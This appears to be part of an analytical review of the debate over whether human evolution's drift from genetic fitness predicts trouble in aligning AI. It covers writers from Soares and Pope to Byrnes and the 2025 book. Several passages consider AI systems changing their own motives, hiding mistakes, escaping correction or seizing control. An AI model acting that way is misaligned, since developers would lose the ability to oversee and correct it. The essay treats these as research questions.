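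Whether uploading would count as a failure for evolution depends on whether evolution was selecting only for physical DNA or also for substitutes. We can't tell from the ancestral record because, as TurnTrout and a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out, it fits both possibilities equally well, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

The rules would give very different results after uploading. Suppose that 10 million people keep their bodies and 100 billion live in simulations detailed enough to include the DNA in their cells. Another trillion run as minds without any genome. (These numbers are invented.)

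| What one counts | Today | After uploading |
|---|---|---|
| People with physical DNA | 8 billion | 10 million |
| People with physical or simulated DNA | 8 billion | 100 billion |
| All human minds | 8 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Humanity has shrunk by more than 99.8% by the first count and grown more than twelvefold by the second. The third count rises the most but no longer has much to do with genes.

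David Johnston suggested asking what a human computer scientist who designed evolution would have been trying to achieve, but suspected that this begged the question. A commenter in Cannell's thread thought Cannell should explain which rule was the best analogy for AI training, instead of appealing to what seemed "reasonable".

Cannell told another critic it was "rather obvious" that information mattered and the medium did not. He sounded less certain under Sotala's post, where he asked whether simulated humans would count towards genetic fitness at all, whether their DNA would have to be part of the simulation, and how accurate it would have to be.

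Cannell's critic warned that with a broad enough definition of DNA, almost any future could count as a success for evolution. In the critic's view, a future that suited evolution would be full of programs trying to make as many copies of themselves as possible. People enjoying play, sex and adventure in a simulation would not qualify, even though evolution gave them those desires. Cannell replied that any simulation of human ancestors would contain a lot of reproduction. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the future such simulations would occupy.

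Uploading is therefore a weaker example than the critics sometimes assume, because they can't show that evolution was selecting for physical DNA in particular. But it may still reveal what people want. If people upload themselves to live longer and don't care whether the computer simulates their genes, any survival of those genes will be a side effect.

### A fixed angle or new options

Cannell and a critic also disagreed over whether greater power makes misalignment worse. Under Sotala's post, Cannell pictured misalignment as the angle between two arrows. One points towards the future that an agent's makers want, and the other shows where the agent takes the world. If L is how far the agent moves the world and θ is the angle, then

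benefit to the makers = L × cos θ

At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so the makers get half the benefit they would get from a perfectly aligned agent. An agent ten times as powerful moves the world ten times as far, so they get ten times the benefit. The benefit they miss also grows tenfold, but the result is not harmful as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. In this picture, human brains were so powerful that they greatly increased fitness despite some misalignment.

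The critic thought this picture was wrong in an important way, because more power gives an agent new options as well as taking it further in the same direction. These may include completely different ways of getting what it wants, and among the new options the agent's goal and its makers' goal may be no better aligned than two random directions. The critic conceded that humans might not have reached this point, since technology has so far produced few options that people prefer but that are bad for fitness, though uploading could change that.

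New options can matter even if nobody's values change. Suppose that fitness depends only on the number of bodies with DNA, while people value bodies and enjoyable experiences equally. On a graph with bodies on one axis and experiences on the other, these two sets of values are arrows 45 degrees apart. At first, technology can only add 10 units of bodies. People accept this, and fitness rises by 10. Later, uploading can add 30 units of experiences but removes 10 units of bodies. People gain 20 by their own standard, so they accept this too, and fitness falls back to where it started.

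The angle between the two sets of values is 45 degrees throughout. If people could always move the world exactly in the direction of their own values, they would increase bodies and experiences equally, and fitness would keep rising. But they can only choose from the available options, and the one they value most may reduce fitness. The misalignment of values can therefore stay fixed while its consequences get much worse.

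Cannell replied that he had used the angle only as a convenient illustration. He had already agreed elsewhere that one version of the model was wrong because it failed to give likely outcomes more weight than unlikely ones. His general point was that misalignment matters only if it changes how well things turn out, and he said this would hold for any model, however complicated. The critic answered that if measuring the distance between goals takes a complicated method, it is harder to say which goals are close.

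Cannell's general point is a sound way to judge the past. But without the fixed angle, past gains are a weaker reason to expect that more power will bring further gains. Cannell thought his critic had little idea which changes were plausible or how human brains would adapt to them. The critic thought the main thing preventing a breakdown was that people were not yet capable enough to cause one.

### Falling birth rates

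Falling birth rates are the best evidence the critics have that doesn't depend on future technology. The world average is now near or below replacement level.

In a comment on Soares's post, the user cubefox argued that most couples in rich countries could have more than five children but have fewer than 1.5 on average, despite politicians' efforts to raise the number. cubefox thought this might be because educated women have to give up more of their careers to raise children. If so, the innate desire for children must be weak, because a career so easily outweighs it. This conclusion is a little too strong, since someone can badly want one or two children and have no desire for a third. Still, someone who wanted to maximize fitness would not feel that way.

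Low birth rates don't show that humans have failed by Cannell's standard, but they fit the idea that new options can separate what people want from what spreads their genes. Sotala gave low birth rates less weight because the decline is recent.

Cannell's defenders replied that natural selection, which one of them described as "error correcting", would reverse the decline. A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 1% of people belong to a group whose women have six children each, while other women have 1.5, and that all the children survive. The group then triples each generation, and the rest of the population shrinks by a quarter. If everyone born into the group stays, its share grows from 1% to 39% in three generations and 72% in four. By then, the total population is larger than at the start.

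The model looks less favourable if people can leave the group. If half of the group's children adopt everyone else's customs, the group never makes up more than a third of the population. The total population falls to about 46% of its original size before it begins to recover, and takes nine generations to pass its starting point.

One critic thought this problem was likely in practice. If evolution could easily have made people want more children for their own sake, it would probably have done so long ago. The critic therefore expected selection to work mainly through cultures, which outsiders can influence. So far, no culture has completely escaped the fall in birth rates that comes with economic development. The critic thought a group could keep all its members only by being so rigid that the outside world would consider it abusive.

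In both versions of the model, selection eventually reverses the decline, so the defenders may well be right about birth rates in the long run. But four generations are roughly 110 years, and nine are about 250. Another critic argued that it doesn't help to say "the training loop is still running" if the loop has already produced something that changes much faster than the loop. This critic thought humans were close to "escape velocity", the point at which natural selection could no longer correct them.

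A defender answered that nothing can escape natural selection, since it will also favour whichever AIs are best at surviving and spreading. The critic replied that this would be a different process from biological evolution, and that if it took over, human genes would have lost control, as the critic had predicted.

Tekofsky's own forecast that selection would strengthen the desire for children depended on a constant environment, which she said was "not gonna happen at our current level of technological progress". Contraception has existed long enough for selection to favour people who have children despite it, but selection can't yet favour people who would refuse to upload themselves, because nobody has had the choice. If uploading becomes available within a century or two, most people will face that choice with drives that selection has barely had time to change. Selection will have much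 longer to work if uploading takes thousands of years or never arrives. The defenders' answer therefore also depends on a forecast that technology will change slowly enough for selection to catch up.

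## What each side concluded about training AI

Most of the disputants could agree that people like food and sex, that few people think about their genes, and that the world population is about 8 billion, but this did not narrow their disagreement about AI.

| Writer | What to expect from AI | What the human case contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Failure by default, without some specific remedy | A clear example of a capable mind that did not adopt the goal it was selected for |
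| Cannell | Success at roughly the rate brains achieved, unless a single AI suddenly takes over | A record of success under a process much like technological progress |
| Sotala | Motives that mostly survive a growth in ability | Weak evidence that trained motives are robust |
| Pope | Fairly good results, for reasons that come from AI research | Almost no evidence in either direction |

Soares, Cannell and Sotala disagree about whether human evolution suggests that aligning AI will be hard. Pope denies that evolution provides much evidence either way, so he could accept everything Soares says about condoms and sperm banks without changing his mind about AI.

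### Technology as a form of evolution

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that the best comparison is between genetic evolution and technological evolution, because the first produced brains in much the same way that the second is producing AI. A genome is a compact set of instructions for a brain's initial structure and learning rules. An AI system's code also specifies a structure and a learning rule, and it is short compared with what the finished network knows. Ideas in research papers play the part of genes. An engineer can intelligently choose ideas from many papers and combine them in one experiment, whereas a child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Cannell thinks this difference mainly makes technological evolution much faster.

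He infers that AI systems as a group should turn out about as well aligned as humanity has been with fitness. This relies on large populations to cancel out the failures of individuals, so he agrees that the comparison would break down if the first AI to pass some threshold suddenly took over the world, a case he likened to a medieval person with magical powers. He considers such a takeover unlikely, partly because engineers choose designs so much better than chance that they weed out many failures. He puts the odds of a decent result at 50% to 90%, which he says still leaves a high chance of doom.

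Populations of AIs may also average out their errors less well than he hopes. A company can run millions of copies of one model, and the copies share its flaws. If five models do most of the world's AI work, averaging across them reduces their independent errors to about 45% of their original size (1/√5), however many copies are running.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what corresponds to fitness in AI development. If ideas about AI design spread when they lead to capable products that sell, then humans' evolutionary success suggests that such products will become very numerous. They will benefit people only to the extent that people copy and buy what benefits them. Cannell's argument requires engineers to select for human welfare, and his comparison doesn't show that they do.

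TekhneMakre expected training to go wrong even with a simple criterion, such as imitating humans. Once an AI became exceptionally good at imitation, it would be optimizing for something else. TekhneMakre offered no evidence for this beyond the human case.

Sotala thought AI developers had an easier task than evolution did. In a post alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he argued that people have "stayed loyal" to their evolved motives even though selection gave them many that compete. He thought an AI trained only on human values might hold on to them even more firmly. But developers reward a model for predicting text, pleasing the people who rate its answers and finishing tasks. A commenter on his post added that training for human values would produce whatever most simply matches those values on the training examples,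 which may be something other than the values themselves.

### What evolution was able to adjust

Pope set out his main objection in October 2022, in a comment under Soares's post. He argues that people were bound to end up indifferent to inclusive fitness, for reasons that don't apply to AI:

1. A genome doesn't contain a person's values. It shapes how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and the values form during that person's life.
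2. Natural selection could therefore influence values only indirectly, by favouring genes for a different learning process or different rewards.
3. A brain can't value inclusive fitness as such without a concept of it. Ancestral humans had no such concept, so selection never had a chance to favour rewards that would lead people to value it.
4. People who learn the concept today do so with rewards that selection tuned for other purposes. It would be an enormous coincidence if those rewards also made them value fitness.
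5. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that holds the values, and an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

Pope compared evolution's position to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of the fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. Alex Flint restated the point as a chain from blueprint to agent to behaviour, in which evolution changes the blueprint and today's machine learning changes the agent. Pope agreed, and added that people would have ended up indifferent to fitness even if inner misalignment were never a problem in machine learning.

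That addition is what turns his explanation into a claim about evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds that alignment is hard according to

new odds = old odds × P(observation if hard) / P(observation if easy)

If people would certainly ignore fitness whether alignment is hard or easy, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the probabilities were instead 0.95 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy, someone who started out 50% confident that alignment is hard would move to about 54%. The human case is strong evidence for Soares's view only if people's indifference to fitness would be surprising if alignment were easy, and the steps in Pope's argument are reasons to think it wouldn't be.

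James Payor agreed that the processes differ but thought the analogy still held. Networks don't have a separate module for values that gradient descent could adjust. Gradient descent follows whichever small changes improve the results, so, like evolution, it takes no account of how a system gets them. Payor expected training to build up a "cognitive mess" that further training would not clean up. As possible evidence, Payor mentioned that retraining a finished language model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text seems hard, though teaching this from the start is apparently easy.

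Payor also argued that ancestral humans did have the relevant concepts, since they could think about having many descendants or a powerful family. Some of these ideas were among Payor's own values.

Pope answered that the two levels of optimization mattered, not whether gradient descent is local or elegant. He accepted that people had concepts related to fitness, and pointed out that they are more likely to value these concepts, as his account predicts. He added that people would find it very hard to learn to value fitness itself from rewards, because differences in fitness show up so long after the behaviour that caused them.

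Pope's reply works for the technical concept of inclusive fitness. But people have been able to think about having many descendants for thousands of years, and a man who wanted that above all could now father many children by donating to a sperm bank. Step 3 explains why nobody grew up wanting inclusive fitness, but not why the wish for descendants stayed so weak compared with other wishes.

Step 5 is also less reassuring than it seems, because an AI may understand human values well and still pursue high ratings, just as a biologist may understand fitness and still prefer to write books. Direct access to the network helps developers correct a bad motive once they have found it, but Payor argues that they can't tell from an improving score which motive they have strengthened.

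In his April 2023 post, Pope added that modern people grew up in the modern world and learned from it throughout their lives, unlike ancestral humans moved to new surroundings. The human case is therefore like training a fresh copy of a system on different data, whereas the worry about AI concerns one trained system that meets new conditions. This is mostly right, but some people did meet new conditions after most of their values had formed. An American woman who was 30 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had formed most of hers without it, and she could still decide to take it.

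The rest of that post attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to culture, which let each generation pass on what it had learned. Zvi Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit each responded to this account, which Kulveit thought was misleading about evolutionary history.

Pope wrote that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thought no sensible developer would do this. A later commenter wondered whether AI models that reason at great length before they answer come close to meeting these conditions. Another replied that training can respond to the written reasoning, whereas evolution can't respond to what an animal saw or thought, and that the model already has some representation of human values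 when it starts reasoning. The same commenter expected developers to move away from models that reason in readable English, which would remove part of training's advantage over evolution.

### Reward as the size of an update

Pope also rejects the common picture of reward as a prize that a system receives and learns to want. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the program takes an action, gets a reward, and changes its internal numbers, or weights, by

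change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

A reward of 2 produces a change twice as large as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 produces none, because the reward is a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and it contains no information about why the programmer wanted that action.

This would explain why the simulated mouse kept running to the corner of its maze after researchers had moved the cheese. On this reading, the mouse was repeating in new mazes what it had practised in old ones, rather than pursuing a strange new goal.

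A small model shows why a larger reward would not have helped. Suppose the mouse responds to two cues, the sight of cheese with strength 1 and the direction of the corner with strength 2. Both connections start at zero, and each update strengthens a connection in proportion to its cue. The cues always agree in training, so the corner connection ends up twice as strong as the cheese connection. Because the corner cue is also twice as strong, it has four times as much influence as the cheese when the two disagree. Doubling the reward makes both connections grow faster, but the ratio stays at four to one. Moving the cheese around during training would change the ratio, because the cues would no longer always agree.

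Pope's description of the mechanism seems correct, and it is a good reason not to expect bizarre goals to appear from nowhere. But it also means that the training examples have to separate the intended behaviour, such as a mouse finding cheese, from everything that happens to go with it. Developers can only do that for the differences they have thought of.

### Would the designer be surprised?

Steven Byrnes agreed with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons. In his January 2025 review of the debate on LessWrong, he replaced natural selection with a story about a designer, a demigod called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning from experience, chooses what they will find rewarding, such as sweet food when they are hungry, and makes injuries painful.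 She tests her design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave well by her standard, then leaves and returns in 2025.

| Ev's story | AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers |
| The learning process and drives she designs | The code, including what it rewards |
| Learning during one life | Training |
| An adult, who is still learning | A trained AI that is still learning |
| 100,000 years without supervision | AIs working things out without detailed human approval |

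Cannell also compares genomes to code and lifetime learning to training, and he is optimistic. So choosing the right comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

Ev returns to find some people arranging their lives around the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. She had made people enjoy the view from high places so that they would climb up and notice food and danger, but some now enjoy such views at home in a *Zelda* game. Byrnes sees a pattern in many of these changes. As people gain technology, their culture tends to drift towards things that satisfy their drives more directly, though a given person may well refuse them, as Byrnes refuses cocaine.

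Unlike people who use condoms, people who take Ozempic are changing one of their own drives because it conflicts with their other desires. An AI that could modify itself might similarly change a motive its makers cared about.

Byrnes partly agrees with each of the earlier positions. As Sotala says, people still like sweet food and still eat when they are hungry. As Cannell and Katja Grace say, people haven't died out, and most still want children. But as Soares says, Ev never managed to give them an explicit wish for fitness. That mattered little in Africa, where people could do little to change their surroundings, but it mattered more as they gained the power to do so.

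He doesn't decide whether Ev succeeded, because she is fictional and many different goals would have led her to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with something synthetic and immune to cancer, she might be horrified or pleased, depending on her goal, but she would be surprised either way. One can therefore ask whether she would be surprised without first choosing her goal, and AI developers can ask whether they would be surprised themselves.

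This avoids the argument about what evolution was "really" selecting for, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Surprise shows that the designer could not predict the result, but the result may still be good. Parents are often surprised by what their children care about, and many are delighted. How worried the designer should be depends on how many of the possible surprises are bad, and Ev's story doesn't include an estimate of that.

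Byrnes considers the objection that Ev should have foreseen much of this. He hopes that AI developers will do better but doubts it, because an AI that can invent technology will have options that nobody thought to list. He takes more seriously the point that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI beforehand and watch it afterwards. He calls supervision the bigger of the two differences.

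Optimists such as Pope and Beren Millidge think supervision could work because it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. The optimists think an AI could learn many such preferences before it could violate them, and ask when it was unsure. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, replies that the AI would have to stay motivated to respect those preferences while its own discoveries kept changing its ideas and options.

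Joel Burget objected that AI models get a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev's people got of hers. The models learn from court judgments, thousands of philosophy books and millions of personal stories, while Ev gave her people a few crude drives. Byrnes answered that the wrenching changes he had in mind had not happened yet, so no one could tell from the models of the day whether their good motives would last through them. Burget's point is strong evidence that an AI will know what people want, but weaker evidence about what the AI itself will want, which was Byrnes's question.

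### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. When asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, Soares began with the book's comparison to human evolution. The comparison appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", where one example is the artificial sweetener sucralose. Nobody who had watched early humans look for ripe fruit would have predicted that their descendants would invent a sweet substance with almost none of the energy that made sweet food worth seeking.

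The book concludes from this that the link between training and an AI's eventual goals will be complicated, and that engineers won't be able to predict it. This conclusion is closer to Byrnes's point about surprise than to the 2022 argument about condoms, and it depends less on whether fitness was evolution's target.

The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the analogy was a fair way to explain that training a system to do something doesn't guarantee it will do it under new conditions. But he thought it was a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because AI developers are trying to make systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and evolution had no equivalent aim. Developers can observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape its behaviour in much finer detail than evolution could, and partly inspect its internal workings.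 They can also train against a desire for power, whereas natural selection strongly favoured the desire to multiply.

A defender of the book answered that MacAskill had mistaken one premise for the whole argument. In the defender's reading, the analogy shows only that training has complicated effects on goals, and the pessimistic conclusion also requires that some of these effects be hard to spot and correct, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. Another commenter thought few readers would find such a careful argument in the book. Both may be right. If the defender is right, the pessimistic conclusion depends mostly on claims about detecting and correcting bad motives in AI, and the history of human evolution provides little evidence about those.

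*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a more optimistic comparison than natural selection. It argues that breeding for a trait is more like training a model for a task, because a breeder has a purpose, sees each generation and decides which animals will have young. One reply was that this leaves out the last step, when an AI might go from being a chatbot to having a real chance to seize control. Developers can't rehearse that step. Giving a disloyal general one battalion at a time won't reveal what he would do with the whole army. Telling a man that he was emperor of the galaxy to see how he behaved wouldn't help either, because he wouldn't believe it.

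The bluntest criticism came in January 2026 from the user peralice, in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*. Peralice thinks that broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, but that AI systems themselves now provide much better evidence. Similarly, someone estimating casualties in a possible war might start from the average of past wars if they knew nothing else, but that average would hardly matter once they knew who was fighting and with what weapons.

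The post also extends Pope's argument. Evolution produces genomes, and a genome may be unable to specify an abstract goal that every adult will hold in every environment, even though some brains do have such goals. Evolution's failure to find a suitable genome is therefore weak evidence about whether developers, who train the "brain" directly, can find suitable weights. It would be stronger evidence if developers could choose only the network's structure and could not intervene afterward.

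peralice accepts the modest conclusion that a selection process can produce something with different goals. A commenter replied that the main argument never needed evolution. If many different networks would get a good score in training, then the score doesn't reveal which of them one has, or how it will behave elsewhere. Human evolution is one example of this. Byrnes seems to take a similar view of the book, since *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he agrees with about 90% of it and disputes some of the reasoning, but thinks there is more than enough support for its conclusions.

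### Evidence from AI models

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, the optimistic Simplicia complains that pessimists won't allow anyone to say "We train for X and get X". She thinks experience flatly contradicts them, because people successfully train networks for very specific tasks all the time. These successes are good evidence that training can shape what a system does, and they favour Pope and Sotala over anyone who takes the human case to show that trained systems never acquire the outer objective. But most of the successes come from conditions close to those of training, and evolution also did well under such conditions.

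In 2023 Pope proposed a more direct test. He listed eight methods of aligning language models, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent improvements in their abilities, such as better ways to choose a model's size. Anyone could pick one from each list and check whether the improvement made the alignment method less effective. He expected none of the 88 combinations to fail catastrophically, except possibly those with alignment methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He was more concerned about models that repeatedly rewrite their own training data, since small changes in their values could build up.

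These tests would show whether developers can keep using the same methods as they build better models, but not what a model does when it gains options it never had in training, the way humans gained contraception. Soares and Byrnes worry about that kind of change, and an improvement in efficiency is not much like it.

A test closer to the dispute would be to train a model in one kind of situation and examine it in a very different one. Developers could, for example, reward a model for honest answers to customers, then check whether it admits its mistakes when working alone on a long programming task. If it did, that would favour Sotala's expectation that motives survive a change of circumstances, whereas a model that stayed honest with customers but hid its programming mistakes would favour Soares's view. Even if the honesty carried over, the test would not show what the model would do if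 it had real power to escape correction.

In a footnote to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice recalls thinking in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have easily observable goals, as intelligent animals do. Language models later held intelligent conversations while showing little sign of any goals. This favours Pope's advice to study AI itself, but it is less informative about AI agents, which developers build to pursue a task over many steps.

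The defender of the 2025 book argued that its examples of strange, unintended behaviour in language models are enough to show that current methods of finding and correcting such behaviour don't work well. The examples support Soares's claim that training has effects its designers didn't want. They don't show that the catastrophe he predicts will happen, because a model that sometimes behaves strangely may be merely unreliable rather than steadily pursuing a wrong goal.
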